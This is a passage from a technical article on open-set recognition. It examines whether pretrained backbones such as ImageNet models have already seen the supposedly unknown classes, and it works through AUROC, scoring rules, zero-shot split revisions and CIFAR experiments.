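# Pretrained backbones in open-set recognition: what changes when the feature extractor has never seen the unknown classes

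## Open-set recognition, pretrained backbones and the problem of prior exposure

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of known classes while rejecting any input that belongs to none of them. An ordinary image classifier is designed on the assumption that every image belongs to one of its training classes, so it always returns one of them. For example, if a phone app for identifying garden birds is trained on photographs of 100 species and a user photographs a bird of another species, an ordinary classifier returns whichever of the 100 names fits best. An open-set recogniser should answer "unknown" for that bird while still identifying birds of the 100 species.

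Most developers would build such an app on a backbone, a network that somebody else has already trained on a very large image collection. The backbone turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its features. The most familiar of these collections is ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that includes many kinds of bird. So a species that the app's developers left out may still be in the backbone's training data. Researchers test open-set recognisers by leaving some classes out of training and measuring how well the recogniser rejects them. If the backbone was trained on those classes, the test may be easier than it looks. Exposure here means that an unknown class was present in the backbone's pretraining data, with or without its label.

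### The task and its usual tests

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with first formalising the problem, in 2013. Their definition uses the idea of "open space", the region of the input space far from any training data. Assigning a known class to a point in that region is risky because no nearby data supports the choice. If f(x) equals 1 where the recogniser accepts x as known and 0 elsewhere, the open space risk is the integral of f over the open space divided by the integral of f over the whole space. The recogniser should minimise a weighted sum of this risk and its training error. The definition is hard to apply directly because nobody knows in advance what will appear in the open space.

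Most experimental work uses a plainer version, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) set out in *Open-Set Recognition*. Let C be the set of known classes and U the set of unknown ones. The training set pairs images with labels from C only. Test images come from both C and U. For each test image, the recogniser returns a probability distribution over the classes in C and a score for whether the image belongs to any of them. Images that score below a threshold count as unknown.

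Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closely related to open-set recognition, but it requires only the score, not a prediction of which known class an image belongs to. It also covers any difference between an input and the training data, including low-level differences such as texture or resolution, whereas open-set recognition concerns new classes. The two fields share most of their test sets, and most of the scoring rules below come from work on OOD detection.

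Researchers usually build an open-set test by taking an ordinary labelled dataset and withholding some of its classes from training. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the standard test uses six for training and four as unknowns. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, with 20 used as known and 180 as unknown. Researchers typically repeat the test over five random splits of the classes and average the results.

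### Pretraining, then a new task

The usual method has two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a network learns from a large, general dataset. The most common choice, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21K is the larger database from which it was drawn. OpenAI's CLIP model learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Pretraining can be supervised, where the network learns to predict class labels, or self-supervised, where it learns from the images alone, for instance by producing similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph.

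In the second stage, developers adapt the backbone to the known classes, either by full fine-tuning or with a linear probe. Full fine-tuning continues to train all of the backbone's weights on the new task, as Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) did in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* with a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A linear probe is lighter because it keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a single linear layer on top. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a linear probe in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* because it is the most common form of light adaptation.

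The choice between a linear probe and full fine-tuning can affect how much of the backbone's prior exposure remains. A linear probe leaves the backbone unchanged, so the features of an unknown class are exactly those produced by pretraining. Full fine-tuning shifts the weights towards whatever separates the known classes, and some of what the backbone had learnt about other classes may fade. How much fades has to be measured, and probably depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts.

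Training from scratch on only the known classes avoids prior exposure to the unknown ones. According to Miyai and colleagues, most studies of OOD detection up to 2023 trained from scratch, largely so that new methods could be compared fairly with older ones. The exposure problem therefore affects only the studies that use pretrained backbones, but those studies are the closest to how people now build classifiers.

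### What "unseen" can mean

Papers in this field call the unknown classes "unseen" or "novel", and the words cover three different conditions.

The weakest condition is that the classifier has no output for the class. The bird app has 100 outputs, none of them for the goldfinch. A class can meet this condition even if its images were used in training. In outlier exposure, for example, developers show the classifier pictures of things outside its list and train it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those pictures. If the pictures included goldfinches, the app would have been trained to reject goldfinches despite having no output for them.

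A stricter condition is that the task's training set contains no images of the class, labelled or unlabelled. The standard tests meet this condition because the researcher removes the unknown classes before training on the task.

The strictest condition is that no images of the class appear in any training data, including the data used for pretraining. If a model is trained from scratch, removing the class from the task's training set is enough to meet this condition. If the researcher uses a downloaded backbone, they also need to check that its pretraining data did not include the class.

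TinyImageNet shows the difference clearly because all 200 of its classes come from ImageNet-1K. A network trained from scratch on the 20 known classes is trained without any images of the 180 unknown ones. If the split stays the same but the backbone was pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-1K, it has already been trained on labeled images of all 180.

| Set-up | No output for the class | No images in the task's training set | No images in pretraining |
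|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure using the unknown classes | yes | no | depends on the backbone |
| TinyImageNet split, training from scratch | yes | yes | yes |
| TinyImageNet split, ImageNet-1K backbone | yes | yes | no |
| Unknown classes chosen from outside the pretraining set | yes | yes | yes |

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) includes one example of the kind of test in the last row. The classifiers in one experiment had an ImageNet-1K backbone, so the researchers picked 20 unknown classes from the wider ImageNet database that do not overlap with ImageNet-1K. Most tests with a pretrained backbone guarantee only that the unknown classes have no output and no images in the task's training set, so those classes may have appeared in the pretraining data.

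The vocabulary of the field has not kept up with this. Geng and colleagues define an "unknown unknown" class as one about which the recogniser has no information of any kind during training, and they state that open-set recognition is about rejecting such classes. Read strictly, that definition rules out any class that the backbone met in pretraining. The standard measure of a test's difficulty has a similar gap. "Openness", in the survey's version, is

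1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (training classes + test classes)),

which comes to 13% for the CIFAR-10 split and 57% for TinyImageNet. Only the numbers of classes enter the formula, so adding an ImageNet backbone leaves the openness of a test exactly where it was.

Tests with exposed classes are still useful. Miyai and colleagues point out that the web supplies both the pretraining data and much of what users later feed to an application, so inputs from outside the known classes will often resemble something in pretraining. This becomes more common as pretraining sets grow. A bird app built on a web-scale backbone will mostly have to reject birds, squirrels and garden ornaments, and the backbone has already been trained on thousands of examples of each. A test with exposed classes imitates that situation rather well, but it is a poor substitute for testing on a newly described species, a fault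 that has never before occurred on a production line, or a product that goes on sale after the backbone's data was collected. Tests with exposed and unexposed classes both seem worth running, but it is a mistake to use results from one in place of the other without measuring how much they differ.

### Measuring separability: AUROC

A recogniser has to score known images higher than unknown ones. The usual measure of how well it does this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images wrongly accepted as the threshold becomes less strict. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) more usefully interpret the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly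 chosen unknown one.

That reading lets us calculate the AUROC by hand. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unknown images score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one known and one unknown image. The known image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. A score that carried no information would put half the pairs in the right order on average, so chance is 50%. A value below 50% means that unknown images tend to score higher than known ones.

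AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be useful even if it is absurd as a measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. But it usually gave real digits even higher probabilities, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%.

The measure does not include accuracy on the known classes, so careful papers report that separately. It also does not depend on a threshold, which anyone deploying a recogniser must eventually choose. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts all three known images but also one of the three unknown images. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95%, which is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones (lower is better).

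The choice of unknown classes also changes the AUROC considerably. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, Vaze and colleagues found that the AUROC was 5 to 6 percentage points lower for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones than for more distant classes. Raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. A difference of a few points between two tests may therefore come from how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, and it would be rash to attribute it to exposure unless the classes match.

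### Four scoring rules

Four scores recur in the experiments on exposure, all based on the feature vector z that the backbone computes for an image x. The classifier's last layer uses z to compute a number called a logit for each known class. The logit for class c is w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is a vector of weights and b_c is a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

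**Maximum softmax probability** is the probability of the most likely known class:

S(x) = max over c of p(c | x).

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced it as a baseline, and nearly every later paper includes it.

**Maximum logit** skips the softmax step:

S(x) = max over c of (w_c · z + b_c).

The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit can rank images differently. For example, a classifier might have three known classes, two of which are similar finches. A clear photograph of one finch might produce logits of 10, 10 and 0. These strongly indicate a finch but don't distinguish between the two species, so the maximum softmax probability is only about 50%. An unfamiliar object might produce weak logits of 3, 0 and 0, which give a maximum softmax probability of about 91%. The softmax score therefore ranks the unfamiliar object as more likely to belong to a known class than the finch, while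 the maximum logit ranks them correctly, with 10 for the finch and 3 for the unfamiliar object.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this problem grows with the number of similar classes, and their results fit. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the average AUROC was 90.1% for the maximum softmax probability and 90.2% for the maximum logit. With the 365 scene types of Places365, the figures were 76.0% and 85.8%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that known images tend to have a higher maximum logit than unknown images and also lower logits for all the other classes. The paper's score is the average gap between the maximum logit and the other logits.

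**Mahalanobis distance** leaves the classifier's last layer aside and works in the space of features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each known class from the training images, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their class means. The score is

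S(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the spread. A step of a given length therefore adds less to the distance in directions where known images vary more.

**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour** dispenses with class means as well. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divide each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction remains. They then find the training image that is k-th closest to the test image and use the negative of the distance:

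S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

The first two scores depend on the boundaries that the last layer has drawn between the known classes. An unknown image that falls far inside the boundaries of one class will get a high score, however little it resembles that class's training images. The two distance scores depend on where the training images lie in the feature space. If exposure changes where an unknown class lies in that space, the two kinds of score may respond differently.

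### The cluster hypothesis

Exposure plausibly makes an unknown class easier to reject, at least when the pretraining used labels. In supervised pretraining, the network has to give every goldfinch photograph a higher logit for "goldfinch" than for any other class. Since the last layer is linear, an effective way to do this is to give all goldfinches nearly the same features, at some distance from those of other classes. Training therefore tends to discard information that doesn't help predict the label, such as pose, lighting and the branch the bird sits on, and to keep information that does, such as the yellow wing bar that separates a goldfinch from other finches. The bird app's developers later remove the pretraining classifier, including its goldfinch output, but they keep the feature extractor, which still maps goldfinches to a tight cluster and still encodes their distinguishing marks.

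Miyai and colleagues argue that labelled pretraining concentrates an exposed class in one part of the feature space, so its images do not cross the boundaries of the known classes. Self-supervised pretraining does not push images of the same class together, so they may be scattered, with some falling inside a known class's region.

A small calculation shows how much tightness could matter. Suppose that the scores of known images follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 2, that the scores of unknown images follow one with mean 0, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. Draw one score from each and subtract. The difference is again Gaussian, with mean 2 and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. Write d for the distance between the means in standard deviations, d = 2/σ, and it is

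AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With σ = 2 the means lie one standard deviation apart and the AUROC is about 76%. Halve the spread to 1 and d doubles to 2, which gives about 92%. The means have not moved.

This somewhat overstates the benefit of exposure, because it reduces the spread of both the known and unknown classes. If exposure reduces only the unknown class's spread, from 2 to 1, and the known classes stay at 2, the AUROC rises only to about 81%. If the known classes already have a spread of 1, the same change raises the AUROC from 81% to 92%. Any benefit of exposure should therefore also depend on how well the backbone handles the known classes.

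Tightness is also not enough by itself. If the unknown scores are 2 higher than the known ones, as could happen if goldfinches fell in the middle of the app's greenfinch region, halving the spread lowers the AUROC from 24% to 8%. The hypothesis needs both a tight cluster and features that keep it away from the known classes.

The Gaussian shape is a simplifying assumption. Lee and colleagues use it to justify the Mahalanobis score, and note that a classifier built on Gaussian classes with a shared covariance gives the same class probabilities as a softmax classifier. But when Sun and colleagues formally tested the features of each class for normality, the features failed. Real feature spaces also have hundreds of dimensions and contain many known classes instead of one, so the percentages above show the direction of an effect but do not predict its size.

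Some evidence suggests that compactness matters in general. Sun and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, one with the standard loss and one with a loss that explicitly pulls images of the same class together. With the nearest-neighbour score, the false positive rate at 95%, averaged over five sets of unknown images, was 29% for the first network and 11% for the second. However, the second loss tightened the known classes, so the result doesn't show whether tightening an *unknown* class in pretraining brings a comparable gain. The cluster hypothesis is still only a hypothesis, and later sections compare it with experiments on supervised and self-supervised backbones.

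Prior exposure could also make unknown classes harder to detect. Vaze and colleagues cite earlier findings that unknown images tend to produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, which partly explains why the maximum logit works. A backbone that has learned good features for goldfinches might produce long vectors and high logits for them. Exposure would then remove one of the cues for detecting unknown images. These arguments don't show which effect is larger.

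### The better-features hypothesis

The main alternative to prior exposure as an explanation is that a backbone trained on more images, and more varied ones, may have better features for every class, including classes that were never in its data. A network trained on a few thousand bird photographs might rely on the colour of the background, whereas one trained to distinguish thousands of kinds of object has learnt about shapes, parts and textures, which describe a new species about as well as a known one. Fort and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way. They suggest that large-scale pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcut learning, which is reliance on superficial cues that happen to work in the training set.

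The best support for this view comes from experiments in which no exposure was possible. Vaze and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the standard tests and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones. They then improved the training of the simplest method, maximum softmax probability, with longer schedules, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing (which softens the training labels). Its AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from the previously reported 57.7% to 82.7%, with the same known classes and no outside data. So when AUROC jumps after a switch to a pretrained backbone, prior exposure to the unknown classes may not be the cause, since a gain of 25 points is possible without it.

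Their theoretical explanation is less rigorous than their measurements. It relies on calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. They reason that a classifier with lower test error should be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign that an image belongs to no known class. But calibration describes a classifier's behaviour on images from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still assign high confidence to every image from an unknown class. The correlation is well supported for networks trained from scratch. It is less clear whether it holds for every kind of pretrained backbone, and Miyai and colleagues dispute that it does.

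Both hypotheses could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If better features explain the gains from pretraining, a stronger backbone should help about as much with unknown classes that were absent from its pretraining data as with equally difficult ones that were present. If clusters explain the gains, they should be larger for exposed classes, and larger still when the pretraining used labels. Most published comparisons cannot separate the two explanations, because the backbone with more exposure was usually also trained on more data. ImageNet-21K, for example, contains more of the likely unknown classes than ImageNet-1K, but also many more images of everything else. Separating the explanations requires backbones that differ in whether their pretraining data included the unknown classes and in as little else as possible.

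## Zero-shot learning: test classes found inside ImageNet

Zero-shot learning, a field close to open-set recognition, revised its standard tests in 2017. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) warned that some published results were flawed because researchers had pretrained on the classes they later tested, and they proposed new tests. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) extended this work in a longer paper with the same main title, published in a journal in 2018. The accuracies below come from the longer paper unless another source is named. These results are old and use a ResNet-101 backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1K, but the fix is still worth studying because it kept the backbone and changed the test classes.

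### How a zero-shot test works

A zero-shot classifier has to name classes for which it has no training images, using a description of each class. The description is usually a list of attributes. Animals with Attributes (AWA) covers 50 animals and rates each one on 85 attributes, such as whether it has stripes. The classifier learns how image features relate to attributes from photographs of 40 "seen" animals. For each photograph of the other ten, the "unseen" animals, it picks which of the ten has the attributes that fit best. A bird identification app could name a goldfinch from a description that mentions a red face and a yellow wing bar, even if its developers had no photographs of goldfinches.

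Several methods do this with a single matrix W. If θ(x) is the feature vector of image x and φ(y) is the attribute vector of class y, the fit between them is

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y).

Training adjusts W so that the correct seen class tends to get the highest fit, F. At test time, the model predicts the unseen class with the highest F. The ResNet-101 features have 2,048 entries, so W is a 2,048 × 85 matrix for AWA. Xian and colleagues kept the backbone frozen.

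In the usual zero-shot test, every image belongs to an unseen class and the classifier chooses only among unseen classes, so it never has to reject an image. A random guess on AWA is right 10% of the time. The score is accuracy averaged over the classes, which depends on how well the features distinguish unseen classes from one another. Open-set recognition instead needs features that distinguish unseen classes from known ones. Tight clusters could help with both, but there is no way to convert a gain in zero-shot accuracy into a gain in AUROC.

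### The overlap and the new splits

Xian and colleagues argue that training the feature extractor is part of training the model, so the pretraining data should not include any test class. They checked whether the standard test classes of AWA, aPY (everyday objects and animals), SUN (scenes) and CUB (bird species) are among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

| Dataset | Test classes | Test classes also in ImageNet-1K |
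|---|---|---|
| AWA | 10 | 6: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig, hippopotamus |
| aPY | 12 | 7: monkey, wolf, zebra, mug, building, bag, carriage |
| SUN | 72 | 6: restaurant, supermarket, planetarium, tent, market, bridge |
| CUB | 50 | 1: indigo bunting |

They also noticed that every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others, although they give no class-by-class figures.

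The "proposed splits" keep the same number of test classes in each dataset but draw all of them from classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. Test classes that are in ImageNet-1K move to the training side, where the classifier is supposed to know them. This fix doesn't require pretraining a new backbone. It wasn't needed for zero-shot tests on ImageNet itself because, as *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) explains, those tests use the 1,000 pretraining classes as the seen classes and take the unseen ones from the rest of the database.

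The new splits are checked against ImageNet class by class, which can miss related classes. For example, the new AWA test classes include "horse". ImageNet-1K has no class with that name, but it does have "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. The new splits therefore remove most but not all of the exposure on AWA.

### Accuracy on the old and new splits

Xian and colleagues tested 13 methods on both splits. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of them, with the old split before the arrow and the new split after it. The last row is an average calculated from their results for all 13.

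| Method | AWA | aPY | SUN | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 57.1 → 44.1 | 35.2 → 33.8 | 38.9 → 39.9 | 37.5 → 40.0 |
| ALE | 78.6 → 59.9 | 30.9 → 39.7 | 59.1 → 58.1 | 53.2 → 54.9 |
| SYNC | 72.2 → 54.0 | 39.7 → 23.9 | 59.1 → 56.3 | 54.1 → 55.6 |
| SAE | 80.6 → 53.0 | 8.3 → 8.3 | 42.4 → 40.3 | 33.4 → 33.3 |
| GFZSL | 80.5 → 68.3 | 51.3 → 38.4 | 62.9 → 60.6 | 53.0 → 49.3 |
| Average of 13 methods | 69.8 → 53.3 | 31.4 → 32.0 | 49.9 → 48.1 | 45.3 → 44.5 |

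ALE uses the formula above. SAE uses a similar matrix but also requires it to reconstruct the image features from the attributes. DAP predicts each attribute separately and then finds the matching class. SYNC builds a classifier for each unseen class by combining a set of base classifiers. GFZSL uses the attributes to predict a Gaussian distribution of features for each class.

Every method lost accuracy on AWA, by between 8.7 and 27.6 points. Their ranking also changed. SAE was the most accurate of the 13 on the old split but ninth on the new one, so a researcher relying on the old results could have chosen a poor method.

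The fall on AWA was almost the same with a second set of photographs. Xian and colleagues collected 37,322 new images of the same 50 animals, and average accuracy fell by 16.4 points on those, against 16.5 on the original images. Scores for individual methods varied more between the two sets. SYNC scored 54.0% on the new split with the original images and 46.6% with the new images, although the classes were the same. Xian and colleagues attribute such differences to sensitivity to parameter settings.

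Xian and colleagues later released a second version of the proposed splits to fix an issue in the first, and they report on the benchmark's web page that performance did not differ significantly. In the revised edition of *Zero-Shot Learning*, the largest change for any method on the original AWA images is 2.2 points, and ALE still scores 59.9%.

### How much of the fall is due to exposure?

On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell more where more of the old test classes were in ImageNet. Six in ten of AWA's old test classes were in ImageNet, and average accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Few were on SUN and CUB, where it fell by about 2 points and by less than 1, respectively. Xian and colleagues attribute the results to this overlap and call the fall on AWA expected.

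The fourth dataset, aPY, does not follow this pattern. Seven of the 12 test classes in its old split were exposed, nearly the same share as in AWA, yet average accuracy rose slightly on the new split. Nine of the 13 methods did better, three did worse and one stayed the same. If exposure alone drove the results, accuracy on aPY should have fallen as it did on AWA.

The likely reason is that the new splits change much more than exposure. The old aPY split used 20 classes from the Pascal photo collection for training and 12 from the Yahoo collection for testing. Only five of the Yahoo classes are absent from ImageNet-1K, so at least seven of the 12 new test classes must come from Pascal. The number of test images rose from 2,644 to 7,924, and training images fell from 12,695 to 5,932. A change in difficulty could have offset a large benefit from exposure, or the benefit could be small. Xian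 and colleagues consider aPY too small and coarse-grained to be conclusive.

AWA has the same weakness, although its results look tidier. At least six of its ten test classes changed, and the six test animals found in ImageNet moved to the training set. The number of training images also fell by 18%, because the new splits reserve some images of seen classes for a different test.

A rough calculation shows what it would take for exposure to explain the whole fall. Suppose that the four unexposed animals in the old test were exactly as hard as the ten in the new one. ALE would then score 59.9% on those four. To average 78.6% over all ten, it would need

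(10 × 78.6 − 4 × 59.9) ÷ 6 ≈ 91%

on the six exposed animals. That is believable for a backbone that had already trained on labelled photographs of pandas and leopards. For SAE the same calculation gives 99%, which is much harder to believe of a method that has only attribute lists to go on. Some of SAE's fall probably comes from harder classes or a less suitable training set. The averages are also consistent with no exposure effect at all, if the old animals were simply easier. Nor is 16.5 points an upper limit, because the new animals could be the easier ones, in which case exposure had been worth more than the fall suggests.

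Difficulty can vary by that much even when exposure is held constant. In the ImageNet tests, none of the unseen classes are in the pretraining set. Xian and colleagues compared the 500 unseen classes that have the most images with the 500 that have the fewest. With the same backbone and the same number of possible answers, SYNC's accuracy was 15.8% on the common classes and 5.8% on the rare ones. For ESZSL, another of the 13 methods, the figures were 11.9% and 4.5%. In relative terms, these gaps are larger than any fall on AWA.

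Accuracy also depends on how closely the unseen classes are related to the training classes. *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) divided ImageNet's unseen classes into three groups by their distance from the seen classes in the ImageNet hierarchy, and accuracy was lower for each more distant group. *Cross Knowledge-based Generative Zero-Shot Learning Approach with Taxonomy Regularization* (2021) describes easy and hard splits of bird datasets. In an easy split, every unseen species has a close relative among the seen ones, as when the lazuli bunting is unseen and the indigo bunting is seen, while in a hard split none does. This complicates the repair of moving exposed test classes, such as the indigo bunting (the only one in CUB), into the training set, because any relatives left in the test set can become easier to recognise.

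One comparison in the evaluation comes closer to holding the test classes fixed. SYNC's published result on SUN used a backbone pretrained on Places, a scene database that includes some of SUN's training and test classes. SYNC reached 62.8% accuracy with that backbone and 59.1% with the ImageNet backbone. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference to the class overlap, but better features for scenes could explain it equally well, since Places consists entirely of scenes.

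A cleaner test would keep the test classes and remove their matches from the pretraining data. *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (2022) reports such a comparison for video. Accuracy on half the classes of the UCF101 action dataset was 58.7% with the overlapping classes removed from the training videos and 69.2% with them left in.

### Adding the seen classes to the test

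Xian and colleagues also tested generalised zero-shot learning, which is closer to open-set recognition. Test images come from both seen and unseen classes, and the classifier has to choose among all of them. ALE's accuracy on the unseen AWA animals fell from 59.9% to 16.8% here, while its accuracy on the seen animals was 76.1%. A classifier evidently loses much of its accuracy on unseen classes when seen classes are also possible answers.

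CMT, another of the methods, has an optional step that first decides whether an image is novel, much as an open-set recogniser would. Adding this step raised accuracy on the unseen animals from 0.9% to 8.4%, while accuracy on the seen animals fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.9%. The paper cautions that the step uses extra supervision about whether an image is from a seen or an unseen class.

These figures suggest that telling unseen classes from seen ones is the harder part of the problem when the backbone has had little or no exposure to the unseen classes. They don't show how much exposure would have helped, because the evaluation includes the generalised test only on the new splits.

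### What the field has used since

Other researchers quickly adopted the new splits. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports 85.8% on the old AWA split, but calls its old-split results inconclusive under a strict definition of zero-shot learning and relies on the new splits instead. *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) also treats overlap between test classes and ImageNet as a violation of the zero-shot rule.

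*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) proposes training from scratch, on the grounds that an ImageNet backbone makes it hard to tell what a zero-shot method has contributed. Models trained this way are less accurate than those that use pretrained features.

Pretrained backbones remained the norm. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) describes fine-tuning a ResNet-101 on each dataset's seen classes as common practice. Video researchers had also found test classes in their pretraining data. *Fairer Evaluation of Zero Shot Action Recognition in Videos* lists published studies by pretraining dataset and marks those with this overlap.

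The proposed splits are also limited because they exclude only ImageNet-1K classes from the test set. If a researcher uses the same splits with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on web images, the backbone may have seen some of the test classes during pretraining.

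## Telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with backbones pretrained on ImageNet

Backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K raise the same problem in open-set recognition. In 2021, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned one on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested whether it could reject images from CIFAR-10. It reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method they cite.

The test is hard because the two datasets resemble each other. Both contain colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and CIFAR-100 has classes similar to several of these, such as bus and pickup truck. But ImageNet-21K also contains automobiles, cats and ships, which may explain part of the gain.

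### The experiment and its explanation

The main backbones were two Vision Transformers: ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and R50+ViT-B/16, which puts a convolutional network in front of a similar transformer. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100, without the usual data augmentation because the features were better without it. They then scored the test images with the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance.

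The 96% AUROC comes from R50+ViT-B/16 with the Mahalanobis score. The softmax score gave 92%. In use, even the better score would have to wrongly reject 19% of the CIFAR-100 images in order to reject 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. When CIFAR-10 was known and CIFAR-100 unknown, the AUROC was 98.5%.

Some of the remaining errors stem largely from the datasets rather than the backbone. The CIFAR-10 images that looked most like known ones include a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". CIFAR-10's automobile class and CIFAR-100's bus class both contain many vans.

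Fort and colleagues' intuition is that the gain comes from less shortcut learning, but they do not test it. Their main illustration plots the features of two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one unknown class, automobiles. In a small network trained only on CIFAR-100, the three classes overlap. In the ImageNet-21K backbone before fine-tuning, they form distinct clusters, but the Mahalanobis scores do not separate the automobiles well. After fine-tuning, the clusters are still distinct and the automobiles get clearly worse scores.

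The plot fits the shortcut explanation, but it fits the cluster hypothesis at least as well, because pretraining on labelled images of automobiles should produce an automobile cluster before any training on CIFAR. The plot shows only three classes in a two-dimensional projection, which isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

### Which CIFAR classes were in the pretraining data

All ten CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in the full ImageNet database. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, built an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 by finding the ImageNet categories that correspond to each class and shrinking their photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. The smallest group they downloaded, for trucks, had 21,939 images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) identifies the source as ImageNet-21K. Some matches are slightly inexact, since the "deer" images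 include some cows and goats, but the backbone had very probably trained on tens of thousands of labelled photographs of each "unknown" class.

ImageNet's labels are often finer than CIFAR-10's. *Accuracy on the Line* points out that ImageNet has more than 100 dog classes where CIFAR-10 has one. Pretraining would therefore have separated borzois from pugs instead of gathering all dogs into one cluster. Exposure to dogs during pretraining could still help, because many small dog clusters are as easy to reject as one large cluster if they all lie away from the known classes.

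The overlap with ImageNet-1K is smaller. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) counts nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 61 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes as overlapping with it. The CIFAR-10 class without a match is probably deer, since the nearest ImageNet-1K classes are antelopes.

Fort and colleagues do not discuss this. They come closest in an appendix on human performance, where they describe taking the test themselves, picking out CIFAR-10 images from mixed groups of 20. Their AUROC was about 96%, the same as the backbone's. They note that people already know what the class names mean, which is "quite similar to the kind of familiarity" that large transformers gain from pretraining. They treat the similarity as a coincidence and draw no conclusion about the test.

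### The same exposure with different results

Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment with other backbones. The table gives the results in per cent, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. BiT-M is a family of convolutional networks, and MLP-Mixer is an architecture that uses neither convolutions nor the transformer's attention. DINO is a self-supervised pretraining method.

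| Backbone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50+ViT-B/16 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| BiT-M R101x3 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |
| BiT-M R50x1 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |

Exposure to the CIFAR-10 classes during pretraining is not enough to produce a high AUROC. Every backbone here except DINO had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K, so their exposure was essentially the same, but their AUROCs range from 81.7% to 96.2%. That gap is wider than the 11 points between the best result and the earlier record, and BiT-M R50x1 did worse than that record.

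These results also fit poorly with a simple version of the better-features hypothesis. The larger BiT-M was slightly more accurate on the known classes than ViT-B/16, but its AUROC was over five points lower with the Mahalanobis score and eight points lower with the softmax score. The close relation between accuracy and AUROC that Vaze and colleagues found in networks trained from scratch does not hold for these backbones.

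Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps the transformer and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. They may be right, but comparing the benefits would require runs of these networks without pretraining, which they don't report. The exposure account lacks the same comparison. The table is consistent with all these backbones having gained from prior exposure, with architecture adding a further difference.

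### A few images, or only the names

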